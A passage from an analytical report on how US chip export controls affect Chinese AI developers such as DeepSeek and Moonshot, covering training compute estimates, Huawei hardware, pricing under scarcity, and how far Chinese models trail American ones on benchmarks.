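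DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million by multiplying the number of chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. heise online's *DeepSeek* calls this rent hypothetical and, citing SemiAnalysis, concludes that the figure is probably only a small part of the total bill. At the $280,000 that Epoch AI cites for a server with eight H800s, buying a cluster of 2,048 would have cost about $72 million, thirteen times DeepSeek's figure, and neither amount includes salaries.

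DeepSeek said the $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. Developers normally test many ideas on smaller models before a large run, and many of those ideas fail. DeepSeek hasn't said how much compute this took, so the figure can't be compared with an American company's whole research budget. It is closer to the cost of repeating the run after someone else has worked out how to do it.

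Even repeating this kind of optimisation would take unusual skill. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a commentary written soon after the release, estimates that only three to five other laboratories had done it well.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

Most of the saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which passes each token through only a few of the model's many specialised sections. If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, training would have taken 18 times as many operations and nearly three years on the same cluster. This comparison somewhat overstates the saving, because a model that uses all its parameters learns more from each token, so a developer could have matched V3 with a smaller one.

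With this design, the chips still have to hold every parameter in memory. At one byte each, V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H800s.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones and take up half the memory. Small rounding errors can build up over a long training run and spoil the model, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

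TechNode (2025) describes two further savings, which mainly help when the model is answering users. A model keeps a record of every earlier token in a text, and for long texts this record can fill the chip's memory. V3 compresses it to about 70 kilobytes per token, as little as a seventh of what competing models need. The record for a 100,000-token document takes up 7 gigabytes instead of as much as 49, so a chip can serve more people at once. V3 can also predict more than one token at a time, which makes its answers faster.

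The H800's slow links were a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models. The experts are on different chips, so the data for each token has to travel to its experts and back. DeepSeek limited the number of servers that one token's data could visit, and had chips send data for some tokens while doing calculations for others.

The company took this further in its next major model, V4. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calculates how fast the links must be to avoid slowing the computation. If each token is represented by *h* numbers and an expert's inner layer is *d* numbers wide, processing a token in one expert requires 6*hd* operations on the chip and 3*h* bytes of network traffic. The ratio is 2*d*, or 6,144 operations per byte for the larger version of V4, so each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second.

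A chip sustaining 700 trillion operations per second would need links of about 114 gigabytes per second by this formula, or 228 counting both directions, as the October 2022 rule did. That rule applied only to chips with links of at least 600 gigabytes per second, so a limit on links alone would have done little to slow a model like V4. However, the calculation covers only the expert layers, and connections between servers are usually much slower than those inside one.

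DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips. The method made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a well-optimised version without the overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast in tasks where delays matter most.

### The models of 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and the smaller Flash. The table shows the results of the same formula for their pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text.

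| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash (April 2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Pro came sixteen months after V3 and took about three times as many operations to train. That is slow growth for an industry whose worldwide stock of chips tripled in 2025, and V4-Pro's total is about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, the old cluster of 2,048 H800s could have pre-trained V4-Pro in less than six months, so V4 isn't proof that DeepSeek obtained many new chips.

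More of the improvement was in running the model efficiently. On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek's previous model and 10% as much memory to store earlier tokens. This matters most for agents, which reread long histories of their own work.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than V4-Pro. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) attributes K3's success to months of work on the model's design and training methods, which Moonshot's chief executive, Zhilin Yang, had described at an Nvidia conference in March.

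### Which chips trained them

Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told Reuters the company had used Nvidia's most advanced chips in China, despite the controls, but Reuters couldn't establish how the official knew. Huawei said its own chips had done part of V4-Flash's training, according to a Reuters story by Baptista. Both accounts could be true. Flash accounts for only a fifth of the pre-training operations for the two V4 models, so Huawei's share of the total was probably small.

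In June, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported a larger test. The Shenzhen government had announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained V4-Pro, adjusting all of its parameters. Post-training follows pre-training, improves a model's behaviour and its skill at particular tasks, and can take far less computation. The cluster would have needed about 15 months to pre-train V4-Pro if it had reached the same share of its peak 16-bit speed as DeepSeek's H800s did. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chips were doing well at inference but still struggling with training.

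DeepSeek's next model may be a better test. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese press report of this plan. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) adds that the Ascend 950 would be the main training hardware. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority. Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026.

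Huawei can probably make enough chips for such a run. One of its planned systems of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about 83 days, if DeepSeek reached the same share of peak 8-bit speed as it did with V3. The system would use less than 3% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. It would be harder to keep thousands of unfamiliar chips working together for weeks with software that has been used far less than Nvidia's.

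DeepSeek is helping to improve that software. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, written for SemiAnalysis, Shan and Patel (2026) describe an exchange in which Huawei supplies hardware and DeepSeek supplies demanding programs and the engineers to make them run well. On 30 September, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of several of its basic software tools. It then published the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash, a newer model, on Ascends, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Other companies can now reuse that work. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. That is plausible for inference, but for training it depends on V5.

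Moonshot's hardware is in dispute. In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of breaking export rules. ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him as saying that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. The claim about acquired servers is more serious, because renting chips in Thailand was generally legal at the time.

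In November Bloomberg reported on documents that show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 servers with B300s inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Even if they are genuine, 32 standard servers would give Moonshot only 256 chips, equivalent to about 640 H100s. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, these chips would take about a year and a half to pre-train a model like V4-Pro. They would be more useful for experiments, post-training or serving customers.

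Very little public information exists about the chips used for Alibaba's 2026 Qwen models. The company seems to be moving towards Huawei chips for inference. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) relays a report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent together ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips to prepare for V4.

### Rationed access and higher prices

When DeepSeek launched V4, it said it lacked the chips to serve the larger model, Pro, properly. It charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for the smaller Flash, citing "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Baptista. The company expected Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems were running in the second half of the year.

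The two prices fit this explanation. Fortune (2026) lists Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens and Flash at $0.28, so Pro is about 12 times as expensive. Pro uses 3.8 times as many parameters per token as Flash and has 5.6 times as many in total, so it probably costs well under 12 times as much to run. The rest of the price gap may reflect scarcity, though companies also charge more for their best product when customers will pay it.

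DeepSeek then began charging by time of day, doubling its rates at peak hours. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares this to how electricity companies manage demand. Such pricing leads some customers to wait until chips are free, so a company can serve more customers with the same hardware.

By August the price of Pro had fallen to 6 yuan (about $0.90) per million tokens of output, but DeepSeek raised it to 27 yuan (about $4) at peak times. These figures come from a self-published column on Sina, *AI大模型DeepSeek为何突然涨价350%* (2026), which attributes the increase to the cost of compute and DeepSeek's wish to earn more money. The new peak price was higher than the launch price. In September DeepSeek priced its new V4.1-Flash at $0.60 off-peak and $1.20 at peak, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026). Those prices are two to four times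 the April price of V4-Flash, for a model with almost twice as many parameters.

Moonshot ran out of capacity within days of releasing K3. The company stopped accepting new subscribers after 48 hours of heavy demand, saying "Our GPUs are feeling it" (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). It reserved all its available compute for existing subscribers (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*). Users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models.

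K3 wasn't especially cheap either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a study that compares the two launches, lists K3's price as $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot had charged $4 for its earlier model in April.

Fortune reported in April that the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic had also raised prices and limited use to cope with demand, so a pause like Moonshot's could have happened without export controls. But the controls make it harder to recover. An American company short of chips can order Nvidia's latest ones at the normal price, while a Chinese company has to wait for Huawei, rent chips abroad under the new rules or pay smugglers several times as much.

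These shortages probably hurt the Chinese companies more than they hurt users of their models. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, and Moonshot planned to do the same with K3, so foreign companies with plenty of chips can serve the models. Much of the revenue then goes to those companies.

DeepSeek has long described computing power as its main constraint, and Shan and Patel write that it "cannot buy the compute it needs". But people who talk about the shortage often have something to gain. For companies, a lack of chips is a more flattering explanation for high prices and slow service than poor planning. It also helps them argue that Beijing should approve more imports or that Washington should relax its rules. American supporters of the controls repeat such statements because they suggest that the policy works, but Huawei and the Shenzhen government benefit from reports that Chinese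 chips are ready for training. Moonshot's decision to turn away paying customers is better evidence than these statements because it cost the company money.

### Do better methods make the controls pointless?

Some argue that if developers keep finding ways to train good models with less compute, a country with few chips can still build what it needs, and the controls mostly cost American companies sales. Scarcity may even help by forcing engineers to be efficient.

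Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They find that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them with little computation. They also counted how often developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for projects linked to China, compared with 0.012 for those linked to the US.

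The difference is large in relative terms, but 0.143 amounts to one extra copy per project every seven weeks. The timing also makes the difference hard to attribute to the controls, because ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rule and would have drawn Chinese researchers to language models anyway. Jin and colleagues present their results as consistent with an effect of US policy, but do not show that the policy caused them.

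Even if scarcity produced better methods, rivals can use them too, because DeepSeek has published detailed descriptions of its models and much of its code. If a method lets every chip do three times as much useful work, a developer with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective compute. Mixtures of experts and 8-bit arithmetic are methods of this kind. The techniques for slow links between chips are an exception, since they help most where the links are slow, and they probably cancelled much of the 2022 rule's intended effect. The 2023 limits left China with chips that are slow at arithmetic, which is much harder to engineer around.

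Efficiency does weaken the controls in another way, by steadily lowering the compute needed to reach any given level of ability. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years. Suppose that the operations needed to train a model of a given quality fall by two thirds each year. A developer with a tenth of a rival's compute could then match the rival's current model in about two years without buying more chips. Controls can therefore delay a particular ability, but they can't withhold it indefinitely. The delay helps if the US aims to stay ahead, but it helps much less if the worry is that China's armed forces will eventually have a model of a certain quality.

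The efficiency argument also tends to leave out large uses of compute other than the final training run. Post-training now often relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, using compute for inference each time, and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that succeed. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. The estimates in the table above don't include any of this post-training compute.

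Finding efficient methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. A laboratory with more chips can test more ideas, and can test them on larger models, where some ideas that worked on small models fail. The chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China said in January 2026 that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical assistance with V3, producing "major training efficiency gains". If so, V3's low cost is partly due to help from Nvidia's engineers, which a developer loses when it moves to smuggled chips or to Huawei.

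Inference may be the largest problem for the argument. Making each answer cheaper doesn't necessarily reduce the number of chips a company needs, because people use more of a good product when it costs less. V4's savings on long texts make it affordable to leave agents running for hours, and these agents use far more tokens than a person chatting. Moonshot's engineers spent months making K3 efficient, but customers still used up nearly all the company's capacity in two days.

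V3 and V4 show that Chinese developers can train capable models with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, which a few thousand H800s can supply in months. Chip controls can't realistically prevent training runs of that size. The largest known run is still American, and nobody has yet seen what DeepSeek's methods would produce with fifty times the compute.

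## How far Chinese models trail American ones, and how much of that is due to chips

In mid-2026 the best Chinese models did about as well on broad, independent tests as American models released four to eight months earlier, though some public rankings showed almost no gap. A chip shortage probably accounts for part of the lag, perhaps two or three months. This is a rough estimate, because nobody seems to have measured the effect directly.

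### Turning test scores into months

The lag is usually defined as the time since an American model first matched today's best Chinese model. Measuring it requires a single score for each model, which is awkward because models take different tests and some tests are much harder.

Epoch AI compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that an American model has held the top score since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14 months. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored that March.

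A later comparison covers open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. It also found that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Gaining 8 points at that pace would take seven months, so the best models had probably started improving faster. When they do, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability.

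The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI models, uses a similar method on tests it runs itself. It assigns each AI system an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and models the chance of success as 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a system whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. The 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high, so it would solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for a newer model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched an American model that was six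 months older, and on hacking tasks it matched one that was four months older.

CAISI committed to its tests before seeing V4 Pro's results, and its figures are close to Epoch AI's. Both facts count against any suspicion that it wanted to find a lag because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls.

People more often quote a much smaller figure. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap "has effectively closed", because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. The percentage comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464.

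That percentage means very little, because Arena's scale has an arbitrary zero and only the difference in points matters. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 to every score would leave that prediction unchanged but shrink the gap to 1.6%. The top American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 thirteen months later, or about 7.5 points a month, so a 39-point lead equals about five months of progress. The gap described as "effectively closed" is therefore similar to the ones Epoch AI and CAISI found.

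The gap between American and Chinese models on Arena narrowed sharply between 2023 and 2025. In May 2023, GPT-4 had over 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026), so voters would have preferred GPT-4 at least 85% of the time. By February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was only five points behind the leader.

*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that leading open models trailed closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months in the first half of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimates how far Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, trails American models on the ECI and on a rival index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

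| Source | Chinese model | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available since 2023 | ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Stanford HAI | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | Arena votes, converted to months | About 5 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 |
| Clark | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | UK AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |
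| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

### Why some rankings show almost no gap

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. The difference comes from the choice of tests. The table shows CAISI's scores for two Chinese models and GPT-5.5.

| Test | Are the tasks public? | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
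|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32% | 39% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | Not reported | 79% |

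Secret tasks are harder to prepare for because a model can't have seen them in training and a developer can't tune for them. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of two recent Anthropic models, but on PortBench it did much worse than an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinese models also did badly on the public hacking test. Another reason is that the mathematics and science tests have become too easy. If every model scores above 90%, a test can't show large differences between them.

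Rankings based on votes have a different weakness, because a person comparing two answers on a website would rarely notice a difference in hacking ability. K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 failed to take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models managed it in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

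A model's score on an index also depends on which tests the designers included. scaling01 notes that short coding problems and agent tasks make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. K3 excelled at these tasks but trailed a seven-month-old American model on a difficult mathematics test.

Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the AI gap between the US and China fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, after GLM-5.2 appeared, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of about 3% in October. One strong release can move such a figure, and it's hard to tell from a percentage how far behind China is in time.

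All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company didn't release a comparable model to the public until June, so measures based on public releases missed that lead for more than three months. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, has warned that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies hold back many models, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but they have less reason to hold them back, since they attract users by publishing strong models early.

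The gap also changes when models are compared by price. CAISI looked for an American model that was as good as V4 Pro and no more expensive, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. A business that needs only that level of ability may see no American lead. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reports that low prices were winning Chinese developers customers around the world, even though the best American models still scored higher.

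### How a compute gap becomes a time gap

A simple formula shows how a shortage of chips might turn into a lag. Suppose that ability depends only on training compute, that American training compute starts *r* times as large as Chinese, and that the two grow at continuous yearly rates *g* and *h*. The lag *L* after *t* years is how far back one has to go to find the US with as much compute as China has now:

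- American compute *L* years earlier equals Chinese compute today: *r* × e^(g(t − L)) = e^(ht)
- Taking logarithms and solving for the lag: *L* = (ln *r* + (*g* − *h*)*t*) ÷ *g*

Suppose American compute grows fourfold a year (*g* = ln 4 ≈ 1.39), Chinese compute grows threefold (*h* = ln 3 ≈ 1.10), and the US starts with four times as much compute. The lag is 1.39 ÷ 1.39 = 1 year at first. After three years it is (1.39 + 0.86) ÷ 1.39, or about 1.6 years, and the US has 9.5 times as much compute as China.

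Real lags are much shorter than this. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a sixteenth of Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. Under the formula, a sixteenfold gap in training compute would mean a two-year lag, but K2 Thinking's ECI score was about seven months behind. Grok 4 took roughly 120 times as many operations as K2 Thinking and scored only two points higher.

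The formula's main omission is improvement in methods. If both countries use the same methods, and improvements multiply the value of each operation at a yearly rate *a*, the lag becomes (ln *r* + (*g* − *h*)*t*) ÷ (*g* + *a*). If methods improve threefold a year, the starting lag falls from 12 months to about 7, and the lag after three years falls from 19 months to 11. Shared progress shortens the lag because the Chinese developer reaches the old American level sooner, even though the ratio of compute hasn't changed.

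Chinese developers get most new methods fairly quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek's R1 scored higher than one of them, o1-mini. In biology, a small academic team nearly reproduced Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 in seven months with limited public information, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even a developer who immediately understands a new method still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, so some lag would remain however many chips Chinese developers had.

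Open publication helps methods spread faster within China. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that this openness helps Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier despite their lack of compute. Most of them publish their models, and other developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026. But American companies can use the published methods too.

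### Training on rivals' outputs

A developer can also send a stronger model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Unlike shared methods, distillation helps only developers that are behind, because the leader has no stronger model to copy.

The evidence on how much compute distillation saves is thin. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 79.8%, and 62.1% on science questions where R1 scored 71.5%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9% and 33.8%. Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3, which beat open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers made other improvements as well, so the sixfold reduction is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

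Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on the outputs of its model, Claude. Epoch AI guesses that training on another model's outputs can cut the compute needed by several times, but probably not ten times. Fairly little data is enough, since about 4 billion tokens can transfer much of the skill of DeepSeek's R1. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

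In the formula, a threefold saving would reduce a tenfold gap in effective compute to 3.3-fold. If shared methods improve threefold a year, the lag falls from 11 months to about 6, close to the measured figure. This match doesn't justify much confidence, because somewhat different guesses about methods and distillation would fit just as well.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might also explain why K3 was so uneven. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a developer copying their public models would collect few good examples of it. That is plausible, but Moonshot may have put less effort into training K3 to hack.

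American companies can make copying harder by restricting suspicious accounts or giving their best models only to selected customers. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons the lag might grow to nine months.

### Other causes of the gap

Money is the most obvious explanation for the gap other than chips. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Chinese state funds complicate the comparison, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. Private investment figures also tend to miss what large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba spend out of profits. Even so, the gap in money is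 wide. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Money isn't the only limit, though. Chinese buyers are paying several times the American price for smuggled servers, which shows that some companies have money they can't turn into chips at normal prices. Zhipu's stock market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to CAISI, so by then it could probably have raised much more money for chips. The shortages of money and chips also make each other worse. Moonshot turned away subscribers because it lacked chips, and a company that can't serve customers has less revenue to show investors.

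American companies also pay their staff more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the American companies pay about twice as much after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Chip controls explain little of this, except that researchers like to work where they can run large experiments.

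The US also started earlier. Google and OpenAI developed the basic design of modern language models and the first reasoning models. OpenAI released GPT-4 five months after the October 2022 rule, when Chinese companies still had the chips they had bought before it, so the controls can't explain why China had nothing similar at the time.

Chinese regulation probably plays a smaller part. Since August 2023, China has required security reviews for many public chatbots. These reviews can delay a launch but don't stop a company from training a better model. Safety testing also delays American releases, and scaling01 estimates that it delays them by perhaps a month more than Chinese ones. Beijing's limits on buying H200s may matter more than its chatbot rules because the limits add to the chip shortage.

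Companies that faced no such controls help to separate these causes. The French developer Mistral could buy Nvidia's chips freely, but its best model had 1,416 points on Arena in March 2026, below DeepSeek's 1,424 and Alibaba's 1,449. Meta is one of five companies that own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and its best model had only 1,335, partly because it had released few competitive models since early 2025. So having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee a leading model, and a good team can beat richer rivals. But all the companies above Alibaba in Stanford HAI's comparison (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) had far more compute, which fits Epoch AI's view that compute is the biggest factor at the very top.

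In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan blamed the shortage of compute on a combination of export controls, weaker Chinese chips and a lack of capital. That seems right, but it is hard to say how much each contributes because some of their effects overlap. For example, a company with twice the money could hire better researchers and also pay more for scarce chips.

### What the trend can show

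The data start too late to compare the lag before and after October 2022, which would be the natural test of the controls' effect. Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries and Stanford HAI's Arena scores both begin in 2023. Chatbots only became a major business after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so there was no similar competition to measure before the controls.

The lag has fluctuated since then without a clear long-term rise. Critics of the controls can argue that years of tightening should have widened it. Supporters can answer that a country with China's engineers would normally have caught up, because copying is easier than inventing, so a steady lag means something held it back. Both readings fit the data. Epoch AI's simpler explanation is that the lag stayed roughly constant because the gap in compute did, though it calls this debatable.

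The shorter lags of 2026 are harder for supporters of export controls to explain. China's share of the world's compute was probably falling and its H800s were getting old, yet UK AISI and Epoch AI both found Chinese or open models closer to the frontier than in 2025. Renting chips abroad, distillation and American delays in releasing models could all have shortened the lag.

Abiri (2025), a law professor who opposes deregulating AI to win a race, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that technological leads don't last, citing the measured gap's fall from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Rivals do soon match any particular ability, but American companies keep producing new ones, so the US has held a lead of several months for more than three years. That lead matters if the most advanced abilities are the dangerous ones.

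Econometric studies don't settle the matter either. The one that comes closest, by Jin and colleagues, doesn't estimate the controls' effect on the lag. Hardware comparisons are even less informative about models. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that before the 2026 change in licensing, the fastest restricted Nvidia chip was 23.6 times as powerful as the fastest unrestricted one. Chinese models trailed by months, although such a ratio might suggest a lag of several years.

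### A rough estimate for chips

The lag formula can at least give an order-of-magnitude estimate. Each time Chinese compute halves relative to American compute, the lag grows by 6 months in the basic version, or by 3.3 months if shared methods improve threefold a year. The 3.3-month figure is more realistic because the basic version greatly overstates actual lags.

It is harder to estimate how much compute China has lost to the controls. If Chinese companies had kept a 20% share of the world's compute, they would have had about 4 million H100-equivalents (H100e) around the start of 2026, instead of the 2.84 million that ChinaTalk estimates they could use. The table shows the added lag for that shortfall and for two others.

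| Assumption about Chinese compute | Shortfall | Added lag, shared methods | Added lag, basic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.84 million H100e instead of 4 million | 1.4 times | 1.6 months | 3 months |
| 10% of the world total instead of 20% | 2 times | 3.3 months | 6 months |
| 1.36 million H100e, without smuggled or rented chips | 2.9 times | 5.2 months | 9 months |

The first row is the best guess for the start of 2026. The second is plausible for the end of the year, since China's share has probably fallen. That suggests chips account for about two or three months of the four-to-eight-month lag. Without smuggling and renting, chips might have accounted for about twice as much.

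The true effect could easily be larger or smaller. It would be smaller if Chinese companies could not have afforded a 20% share, or if reserving their best chips for training protects their leading models. It could be larger because many of their chips are H20s and Ascends, which are poorly suited to training, and because the formula leaves out the slower rounds of experiments that a shortage causes. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that this slowdown compounds over time.

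### Close on tests, far apart in computing power

A test measures what one copy of a model can do, and running one copy takes very few chips. CAISI ran V4 Pro on Nvidia H200s and B200s in the cloud, so the model's scores don't reflect the slow or rationed service that customers in China may get.

The US leads China by far more in computing capacity than in model scores. Of the AI compute added since 2022, the US has about seven times as much as China, so at equal efficiency it could run about seven times as many copies of the same model. The gap between the two countries' largest sites is even wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

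Test scores also rise slowly with compute. Under the basic formula, a developer with a seventh of a rival's compute is less than a year and a half behind, or about nine months behind if the two share methods. The same ratio matters much more to a country that wants AI agents working for millions of businesses, because a seventh of the chips can run only about a seventh as many agents.

Tests also usually limit how long a model may work. CAISI allowed each model the equivalent of about a million tokens per task on its hacking and program-rewriting tests. Outside a test, a company with spare chips can let a model work for much longer, or have it try many solutions at once and keep the best. American companies can do this more often, including when they use AI to develop their next models.

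## What experts expected and how their forecasts fared

Most people who predicted the effects of the chip controls correctly expected that chips would become scarcer for Chinese companies and that China's own chip industry would grow faster. They were much less accurate about amounts, especially Huawei's output. Their largest errors came from misjudging what the US and Chinese governments would decide.

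### Predictions from 2022 and 2023

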